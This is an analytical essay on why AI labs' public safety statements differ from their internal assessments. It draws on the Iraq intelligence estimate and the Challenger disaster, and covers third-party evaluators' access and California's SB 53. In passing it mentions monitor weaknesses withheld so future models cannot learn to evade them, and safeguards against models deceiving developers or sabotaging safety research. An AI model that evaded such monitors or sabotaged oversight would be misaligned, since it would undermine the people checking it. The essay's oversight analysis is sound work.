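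A threshold turns an estimate into a yes or a no, which loses the most information when the estimate is close to the threshold. If Anthropic's speed-up had been 1.2, "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have been misleading. Brinsa reports a speed-up of 1.97, and the phrase left out how close that was to 2. So if thresholds are the cause, internal and public texts should differ a lot when estimates are near the threshold and hardly at all when they are far from it. Whether the public text suggests more or less concern than the internal one depends on the burden of proof. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities, so its decision may have suggested more concern than its staff's estimates did.

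A company also has to publish one view when its staff hold several. Suppose nine members of a ten-person safety team put the chance of a serious accident at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%, so a company that publishes the median gives a risk about twenty times lower than one that publishes the mean. Either way, nobody outside learns that one expert puts it at 20%. If this is why stated confidence changes, staff at both ends of the range should complain that the public text isn't what they believe. A lab could avoid the problem by adding a few words about the disagreement. As Brinsa notes, METR's team wasn't unanimous about Anthropic's pace in October, and METR presented its conclusion as the view of most of the team.

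The last cause is publication delay. Anthropic's August report described the company as of 15 July and came out a month later. If delay explains a gap, the public text should closely match an older internal one. Delay can't explain the missing doubt about the factor of 2, because the private and public versions of that report had the same cut-off date.

Delay matters more when a lab uses models that it hasn't released. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, a date that outsiders miss if they only watch launches. Mowshowitz writes that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in a Claude Haiku system card, to about 1.9. While models are improving, old information will usually be too reassuring about their abilities, but it will be too alarming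 about any flaw that the lab has since fixed.

### Secrecy, lawyers and money

Secrecy should lead a lab to cut facts from its public documents more than expressions of doubt. In the August report, Anthropic described some weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That is a sensible precaution, since a future model could learn from the description how to evade the monitors, but it also removes some of a reader's grounds for doubting them. If secrecy were the only reason stated confidence changed, though, a lab would cut reassuring details as readily as worrying ones whenever they were equally useful to a rival or an attacker, and it would keep any hedge that revealed nothing sensitive.

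Lawyers and press staff also edit public texts. Lawyers like broad warnings and dislike specific admissions, so they probably add statements about what "may" happen and remove statements about what did. Press staff like short, quotable claims, so they are likely to remove numbers and conditions. Both kinds of edits probably happen late, after the safety team approves a draft and before the company publishes it.

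Competition and fundraising should lead a company to tell each audience whatever helps the company with that audience, especially around launches and share sales. This theory can explain almost any claim, because claims of danger may help a company as much as claims of safety. Testing it requires predicting in advance which claims help with which audience. Customers want a model that follows instructions, so the theory predicts that launch pages will overstate alignment, as OpenAI's page for Astra did. Investors want fast progress, so it predicts that companies will acknowledge acceleration more readily in a prospectus than in a safety document. Anthropic's prospectus and system card from November fit that prediction, although the company had legal reasons for keeping the prospectus current.

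People can also overstate things without gaining anything by it, as British universities seem to have done in their press releases on health research.

### When the internal text is the guarded one

Employees of AI companies know that a court may read their messages. Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's private disputes public, and California has subpoenaed the company. An employee with doubts about a safety test may now prefer to phone a colleague instead of writing, or may copy in a lawyer so the company can try to keep the message out of court.

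If staff tone down their writing because it could be used in legal proceedings, internal documents should become blander after a lawsuit or subpoena, while anonymous surveys of the same staff should show no change in their beliefs. California announced its investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, so anyone with access to the company's messages could compare those written before and after. But some worried employees may write down more of their doubts, so they can prove later that they raised them.

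There seems to be no published evidence that AI labs' internal writing has become more guarded, but it may have. Agreement between a lab's matched private and public texts therefore doesn't prove that the lab is candid, since it may be guarded in both.

### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on going to war, US intelligence agencies published a white paper on Iraq's weapons. Three days earlier, they had finished a classified paper on the same subject, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their most authoritative joint judgement. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents side by side.

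| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production," "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information," but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
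| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme, but the Department of Energy thinks they probably aren't part of it | "Most intelligence specialists" link them to it, but "some" don't |
| A drone for biological weapons | Probably, but the Air Force disagrees that this is its main purpose | Probably, according to "most analysts" |
| Ways to deliver biological agents | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

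The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told Senate staff that he had removed phrases such as "we assess" purely for style, because he didn't know whose name would be on the paper and therefore who "we" would be. A note from May 2002 is good evidence for this, since in it he gave the drafter the same advice and called it "non-substantive." But the agencies had published a similar paper in 1998 that used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases like "the evidence strongly suggests." The officer's reason explains why "we assess" was removed but not why nobody replaced it with another hedge.

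Officials cited secrecy in the case of the tubes. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this cover story was plausible. That was a fair reason not to name the Department of Energy, but it left readers unaware that the doubters included the government's nuclear experts. The word "most" also depended on which agencies were counted. Four agencies linked the tubes to a nuclear programme and two didn't, but two of the four only collected intelligence. The four agencies that analysed evidence from all sources were evenly split.

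Somebody added the words about the US homeland, and neither style nor secrecy explains the addition. The classified paper discussed such attacks in a different passage and predicted them only if Iraq's government feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge. Somebody may have merged the two passages and lost the condition. Another edit lowered the stated confidence by adding the hedge "probably including".

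The US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons lost some of its caution in summary, before any of it was made public. Several analysts told Senate staff that its opening judgements were less careful than its body. A CIA specialist in biological weapons said the flat statement that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess." Only people with security clearances could read that statement, so the hedge wasn't left out for the public's benefit. Analysts wrote the estimate in three weeks instead of the usual months, but the Senate committee didn't think more time would have fixed its main flaws.

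Another classified paper of that year shows that an organisation doesn't always compromise when its offices disagree. Two CIA offices disagreed about Iraq's links to al-Qaida. A senior official had asked the writers to "lean far forward," and in June she had the counterterrorism office's version published without the regional office's agreement. An introductory note called the approach "purposefully aggressive," but the regional office thought the note didn't properly convey the disagreement. Four days after publication, the CIA's ombudsman received a complaint that the paper was misleading.

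People still dispute whether anyone meant the white paper to mislead. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) called the differences "misrepresentation of intelligence by the intelligence community itself." The Senate committee agreed that the missing caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements, but found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their views on Iraq's weapons. Prados points to a July 2002 draft of the white paper in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, written before Congress had asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. The draft is good evidence that the government wanted a public case early on, but it doesn't show who removed the hedges, because officials later took the paper's main judgements from the classified estimate, according to the Senate committee.

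In the white paper, the agencies wrote that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Stated confidence rose again three days after the paper came out, when President Bush warned in a speech that the final proof could come as a "mushroom cloud." In *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, Wyden objected that listeners would infer that Iraq had nuclear weapons or soon would.

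The comparison with the white paper holds even though AI labs' public texts more often make safety, rather than danger, sound more certain. In both cases, cutting hedges strengthens the document's conclusion. This made the white paper's case that Iraq was dangerous more alarming, and it makes a risk report's case that models are safe more reassuring.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Intelligence agencies put dissents in signed footnotes, which labs seldom do, so an omitted doubt is harder to trace in a lab's documents. The Senate's staff also received more than 30,000 pages and interviewed more than 200 people. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the classified estimate's main judgements overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, so the estimate was not a standard of truth. Labs' private documents can have the same fault, as Anthropic's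 February rating for known biological weapons probably did.

### The Challenger estimates

After the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official accident report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and NASA's managers gave the very low ones. At the managers' rate, Feynman wrote, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

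The engineers' figure was close to the historical record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and thought great care might bring this just below 1 in 100. NASA replied that those rockets carried no people. In a 1985 safety analysis, it argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

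Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79%, so the clean record was hardly any evidence for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% on the engineers' estimate and 0.025% on the managers'. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68.

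Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding them, or that they may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The 1985 analysis is some evidence that they were sincere, since it was a technical study of flying a plutonium power supply rather than promotional material.

Feynman also described how NASA's standards slipped. The US aviation regulator counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA's engine programme came to count only a complete fracture. Feynman observed that "with this definition no engine has yet failed." Anthropic similarly changed its test when it reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, though the new wording may well be better.

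The comparison with NASA fails in other respects. The disagreement there was between managers and engineers, and Feynman didn't know whether the managers' figure was for "internal or external consumption." The heads of AI labs have published frightening estimates under their own names, which NASA's managers never did. The shuttle's record eventually showed who was right, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

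### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who doubt a technology least are those who are committed to it but don't make it, such as its managers and users. This challenged the assumption that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it. In his account, the makers have some doubts because they know the technology's weak points, while managers and users mostly hear about the finished results. Outsiders who distrust the organisation or favour a rival technology doubt it most. On a graph of doubt against distance from the technology, the committed people in the middle form a trough.

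This would explain overconfidence without dishonesty, and Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines partly fit it. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. They were closest to the work, yet about thirty times more confident than Marshall's engineers. Perhaps makers can also become attached to their own work, or to the company that sells it. MacKenzie presented his curve as schematic, not measured, so one exception doesn't refute it.

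In an AI lab, the trough would put the people who test models among the doubters and the sales staff among the believers. Alignment researchers at Anthropic have been very blunt about the risks, and anonymous employees at the labs have called their executives out of touch, which both fit this pattern. Coxon's claim that executives share their researchers' fears and only sound calmer in the press contradicts it, as does Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. But some executives, such as Dario Amodei, were researchers themselves, so they aren't distant in MacKenzie's sense.

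Confidence that a technology will work usually goes together with confidence that it is safe, but the two can also separate in AI. A researcher can fear AI because they are very sure it will work, whereas someone who doubted a missile's accuracy was doubting that it worked. A lab could test the certainty trough cheaply by asking testers, other researchers, managers and sales staff the same question about risk in an anonymous survey. If the idea holds, concern will be lowest among the committed staff who are furthest from the research.

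### Which causes fit the AI cases?

| Case | Causes that fit | A cause that fits badly | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" | Threshold, summarising, press review, competition | Delay, since both versions had the same cut-off date | Whether the summary for Anthropic's leaders included the doubt |
| "0 of 16 participants" | Summarising, disagreement among staff | Secrecy, since the system card disclosed that five people had first answered otherwise | Drafts of the sentence |
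| "Very low" risk while the bioweapon filters were off | Ignorance, then delay | Competition, since Anthropic later published the failure | Who learned of it in April, and why the correction took until August |
| Opus 4.6's overstated skill at hidden side tasks | Delay | Competition, since the error made the model look worse | When staff found the problems with the experiments |
| OpenAI's "all evidence suggests" after the Hugging Face break-in | Haste, press review | Competition, since the error didn't clearly help OpenAI | Investigators' notes from 19 to 21 July |
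| Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Competition, press review | Summarising, since the system card claims less | Drafts of the launch page |
| Threshold met in Anthropic's prospectus, a day after a more doubtful system card | Legal review, a threshold with two routes, competition | Secrecy, since Anthropic published both | Drafts and approval dates for both texts |

Four of these cases could have happened without anyone meaning to mislead. Anthropic couldn't have reported a filter failure it didn't know about, although this doesn't excuse the wait after April. The mistake about Opus 4.6 made Anthropic's own model look more dangerous. OpenAI released its account of the break-in before anyone had read most of the evidence. The survey had fifteen estimates below 50% and one unclear answer after Anthropic went back to the five people who had first answered otherwise.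 Several people retelling that result could easily turn it into "0 of 16."

The description of Astra most strongly suggests a wish to impress customers, because whoever wrote it made stronger claims than the system card contains. The writer could have wanted to impress customers without meaning to deceive them, and may never have read the card's section on alignment.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" fits several causes about equally well. Somebody who simply compared the central estimate with the threshold would have written it, and so would a press officer who found the doubt confusing or a manager who worried about regulators. The published documents don't show which of these happened, but an internal summary might. If Anthropic's leaders received the same sentence without the doubt, the audience probably had little to do with the omission. If their summary included the doubt, somebody chose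 to leave it out of the public version.

Drafts with tracked changes would be even better, because they show who removed a hedge and when, and sometimes include a comment on the change. The Iraq officer's note from May 2002 is the best evidence for his innocent explanation, and it exists only because he gave the advice in writing. METR does something similar for its own work in an appendix on how its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report differ.

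Counting the hedges removed between drafts would help show whether an editor was only cutting for length, though even a complete set of drafts wouldn't show why the editor chose one hedge over another. Suppose a draft contains 40 hedges on reassuring claims and 40 on alarming ones. An editor who only wants a shorter text should remove roughly the same share of each. If the editor removes 30 from the reassuring claims and only 10 from the alarming ones, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in ten thousand times. This test should work on system cards, which contain plenty of both kinds of claim, but it wouldn't have worked on the Iraq white paper, where nearly all the main judgements were alarming.

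Comparing several labs would separate the causes they all share from those only some have. Someone with permission could compare the private reports behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with what Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI said publicly at the time. Summarising should produce gaps in stated confidence at all four labs, while fundraising should make the gaps wider at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were heading for initial public offerings, than at Google and Meta, which can fund their AI research from advertising.

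## What does the change do to outside oversight?

Whatever the reason for a change in stated confidence, people outside the lab must rely on the public document if they can't see the internal one. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the UK House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly enough before release. She also asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A government with no evidence of its own could only repeat what the labs had told it, including any overconfidence.

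Many other people rely on the same texts, and they can go wrong in different ways.

| Reader | If the lab sounds too sure of safety | If it sounds too worried | If it is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Leaves a dangerous model alone | Restricts a model that was safe enough | Can't tell which lab to inspect first |
| Legislator | Puts off a law the country needs | Writes rules against the wrong danger | Can cite the same testimony for or against a bill |
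| Business customer | Gives an AI agent too much access | Turns down a useful product | Can't compare two suppliers |
| Evaluator | Spends its few days of testing on other risks | Spends them on a false alarm | Has no definite claim to test |
| Rival lab | Copies a safeguard that doesn't work | Drops one that does | Can't reproduce the safeguard |
| The lab's own board | Approves a release too early | Delays one for nothing | Leaves the decision to the executives |

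The table includes rival labs because, Cotra writes, public documents are the main way AI companies learn about each other's safety work. Sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Researchers at the labs tell her they read other companies' system cards and risk reports for practical help with training and monitoring. They usually find too little detail, so vagueness is probably the biggest problem for these readers.

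### What a wrong impression costs

Suppose a regulator can order extra safeguards, which impose a loss of 1. If the danger is real and the regulator does nothing, the loss is 4, and the safeguards would prevent all of it. When the probability of danger is p, the average loss from doing nothing is 4p, so the regulator should act when 4p is more than 1, or when p is above 25%.

Suppose the lab privately puts the probability at 42%, but its public text suggests about 10%. The regulator expects an average loss of 0.4 from waiting, which is less than the loss of 1 from acting, so it does nothing. If the private figure is right, the expected loss from waiting is 4 × 0.42 = 1.68, so the public wording has increased the expected loss by 0.68.

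The opposite error, overstating the risk, causes nearly as large a loss. If the lab privately puts the risk at 10% but its public text suggests 42%, the regulator acts and incurs a loss of 1. Waiting would have led to an average loss of 0.4, so the error adds 0.6.

Vague wording causes a third kind of loss. Suppose half of all labs privately estimate the probability at 42% and half at 10%, but all publish the same sentence, such as "we have not yet reached the threshold." A regulator who knows this split can only use the average, 26%, and so acts every time, for a loss of 1. With each lab's real number, the regulator would act in half the cases and wait in the rest, for an average loss of (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7.

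A large gap in confidence can also be harmless. If the private figure is 20% and the public text suggests 5%, the regulator should wait in both cases. But a bank that could spend 1 to avoid a loss of 10 should act at any probability above 10%. If it relied on the public text, it would wait and face an expected loss of 2 rather than spend 1. A lab that publishes one statement for all readers can't know whose decisions it will change.

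### When readers learn to discount

After a few unpleasant surprises, a regulator will start to correct for the labs' habits. Suppose most labs make danger sound about a quarter as likely as they believe it is. A regulator who multiplies every public figure by four will read 10% as 40% and act, which is right for those labs. But the regulator will also read 40% when a candid lab believes 10% and publishes 10%, and that lab will have to adopt safeguards that a 10% risk doesn't justify. It could have avoided them by publishing 2.5%. Applying the same correction to every lab therefore gives candid labs a reason to start understating the danger.

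Readers discount warnings too. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's harms. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money. These are reasons to check a warning, but a self-interested warning can still be true. A regulator who assumes that labs exaggerate danger fourfold will read an honest estimate of 42% as about 10%, do nothing, and bear the same expected loss of 1.68 as before.

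The problem is worse when readers adjust a lab's estimate in opposite directions. If one legislator multiplies an estimate of 10% by four and another divides it by four, they end up with 40% and 2.5%, and the lab's number hardly informs the debate.

### What evaluators may see and say

An external evaluator can reduce guesswork by reading a lab's internal documents and publishing its own verdict. It can also speak to legislators directly. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026), METR's president, told a subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed from AI systems.

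How much an evaluator can add depends on the terms it works under, and METR's terms varied a lot in 2026. For example, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it wrote the first draft of a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could then edit.

| METR's work | What METR could use | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four labs, February to March | Internal models with their written reasoning, and non-public evidence about controls | Approve which non-public evidence appeared, with no editorial control |
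| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of testing | Review and edit it, subject to METR's approval of the final version |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |

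METR said that the four-lab project involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier engagements. The phrase "no editorial control" comes from METR's own thread, which Backlist reposted. A company that can withhold evidence still has some influence over how convincing a report is, even if it can't change the argument.

In October 2026, METR published an account of its approach to risk assessment, including two rights that it then used in its work at Anthropic. METR may disclose that a company made redactions, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without the first right, readers couldn't tell a complete report from a redacted one. The second helps them judge how far they can rely on the published argument alone.

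The second right also goes further than METR's earlier practice. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought Anthropic had correctly labeled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. The newer right also covers redactions that hide why an evaluator agrees with a lab.

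Anthropic announced its own new terms the day after METR published its approach. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

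Anthropic kept the power to redact and used it heavily on the November assessment. Under these terms, a lab can't stop an evaluator from publishing an alarming verdict, but it can remove so much of the evidence that outsiders have little reason to believe the verdict.

Some governments test models themselves. In *USA*, a written question and answer in the British Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the government says its AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. That gives British officials a source besides system cards. But they can't learn from testing a finished model how fast a company's research is moving, or what its staff believe about the next model.

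### What readers still take on trust

Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators to be honest, but should have to rely on their judgement as little as possible. She wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for readers to form their own views, which would also make it easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this, although METR didn't share its prompts or code. The heavily redacted November assessment did much worse by that standard.

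Readers also have to trust that METR looked in the right places. Employee-like access helps, because an evaluator can search for documents that nobody thought to send it. But six people can't read everything a large company writes, and searches won't find doubts that staff only mentioned aloud.

METR also can't do this kind of work for long without invitations from the labs, and any lab could stop inviting it. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have provided access and free use of their models. Nothing suggests that METR has changed a verdict to keep getting invitations, but readers can't rule out some pressure on its wording.

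### Should Congress subpoena the evidence?

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report and everything else Anthropic and Dario Amodei know and really think about the subject. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if there was no other way to get the report.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide the unredacted report. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but called this a trade-off and accepted that it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

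Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a good answer to the objection as White put it, because a rival learns nothing from a document that only a committee reads.

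It doesn't deal with leaks. If each person with a copy had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 20 people would be about 18%. Everyone who holds the evidence also becomes a target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. If a leak helped other labs go faster, the committee would have worsened the problem it was investigating. Letting a few members read the report in a secure room, without copies, would considerably reduce that risk.

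A politician could also misuse internal documents by quoting the most frightening or most soothing line and leaving out the rest, and the other side couldn't correct the impression without revealing more. Some internal documents would be more dangerous to disclose than METR's report. For instance, Anthropic's unredacted risk report describes weaknesses in the company's monitoring. That is a reason to demand specific documents instead of everything the company knows.

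A subpoena to Anthropic alone would also penalise the company that let METR see so much. Other labs might conclude it is safer to keep evaluators out. Congress could avoid this by sending similar demands to all the leading labs, including those that have shared less.

Congress might also struggle to interpret what it received. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that it should rebuild the in-house technical staff it lost in 1995. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine much of the redacted evidence, so a few generalists with a week to prepare would probably not do better. The generalists would need help from outside experts who were also allowed to read the evidence.

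Politics may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). Regulators can act without him. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October.

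A confidential subpoena for specific documents from several labs seems worth the risk if Congress gets technical help. It should cover drafts and internal summaries as well as METR's full report, because the report probably doesn't show who left Anthropic's private doubt out of the August text.

### Has a confidence gap changed an official decision?

No official is known to have decided differently because a lab sounded surer in public than in private. This would be hard to prove, since officials seldom say which statement persuaded them, and nobody can observe what they would have done had they seen the private version. In the weeks before METR disclosed the private doubt, no official seems to have cited Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" as a reason to wait.

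In the nearest example, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board didn't say which statements it meant, and Altman was back within days. Byrne's letters are some evidence that fuller disclosure prompts scrutiny, because he wrote the first one about three weeks after METR published. But he was responding to METR's findings and redactions, and his letters don't show that the August wording had deterred scrutiny.

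More accurate wording would not have changed every decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection to a pause, as quoted by Axios, was about China, not the size of the risk. In the example above, an official who put the harm from acting at 3 instead of 1 would act only if the probability were above 75%, and so would not act at either 10% or 42%.

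## What does the law require of safety statements?

Several laws forbid misleading statements, and some require AI labs to publish safety documents or send them to officials. These laws protect different readers, so a sentence that is lawful in a system card could be unlawful in a prospectus. No law in force in December 2026 requires a lab to express the same confidence about safety in private and in public.

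### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, sets out the duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by unsupervised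 AI or a model's escape from control. The law does not require a probability, a range or a list of doubts, so describing a risk as "very low" is apparently enough.

The law also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from a developer's models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It bars large developers from misleading anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. That second ban probably covers a claim like "not yet by a factor of 2," because the factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's framework. OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most aligned model is less likely to fall under either ban, since it mentions neither a catastrophe nor the framework. The law doesn't distinguish between understating and overstating a danger, so a lab could break it by doing either.

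Neither ban applies to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances." Anthropic's February rating for known biological weapons, issued while its filters were off for tens of thousands of people, looks like an honest mistake. Whether it was also reasonable would depend on how easily someone could have discovered that the filters were off. In cases like the factor of 2, an internal memo full of doubts would be the best evidence against the company.

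According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators added this exception late and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers face it. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale.

### Two versions under one law

SB 53 requires both private and public documents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final law makes the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. Officials may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, but the clause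 that allows this doesn't mention the summaries.

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A future investigator could therefore compare some published documents with their unredacted versions. But the rule covers only redactions. A company that rewrites a doubtful sentence to sound more confident doesn't obviously have to disclose the change or keep the old wording.

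*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose their evidence while government bodies verify their claims. The statute provides much more fully for disclosure than for verification. The Office of Emergency Services has no right under it to inspect the internal memos behind a company's public safety conclusions, so verification depends largely on the attorney general's subpoenas, evaluators, and employees who report concerns.

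### Who may speak up

An employee who thinks a public report expresses more confidence than the evidence supports could report it as a violation of SB 53. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing "covered" employees who make such reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates and share reports with their directors each quarter.

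The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Legislators also removed contractors. METR's staff at Anthropic, who have employee-like access and are best placed to compare private and public texts, aren't covered because they aren't Anthropic's employees. Nor is anyone who goes to the press or posts on X, as Jacob Coxon did. An older California law still protects other employees who report violations to the authorities.

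### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them.

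OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance." It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest the stricter reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

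OpenAI's defence is weaker than the spokesperson's confidence suggests. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had to use substitutes. It also reported that US government testers found the model still producing new results after tens of hours of cybersecurity analysis. That was one kind of work, so it doesn't prove general autonomy, but it is evidence against OpenAI's defence.

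OpenAI also used two different burdens of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule this out, even without definitive evidence, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would have struggled to rule out autonomy without a robust test, and would then have needed the safeguards under its own reading of the framework. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use only checked the model's work afterwards, and the company wrote that this wouldn't be adequate for the formal safeguards report.

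The good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI if the Midas Project is right. The exception covers statements, but failing to comply with a published framework is a separate violation with no such exception. An honest misreading could therefore excuse what OpenAI wrote about its compliance, but not the release itself. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome is public.

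Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires companies, at minimum, to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. This gives companies a reason to write vague plans, because a vague promise is harder to break. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from Calvin and Johnston, who said an internal OpenAI model appeared to have reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development can continue.

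### Enforcement so far

No public penalty under SB 53 seems to exist yet. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites only older laws.

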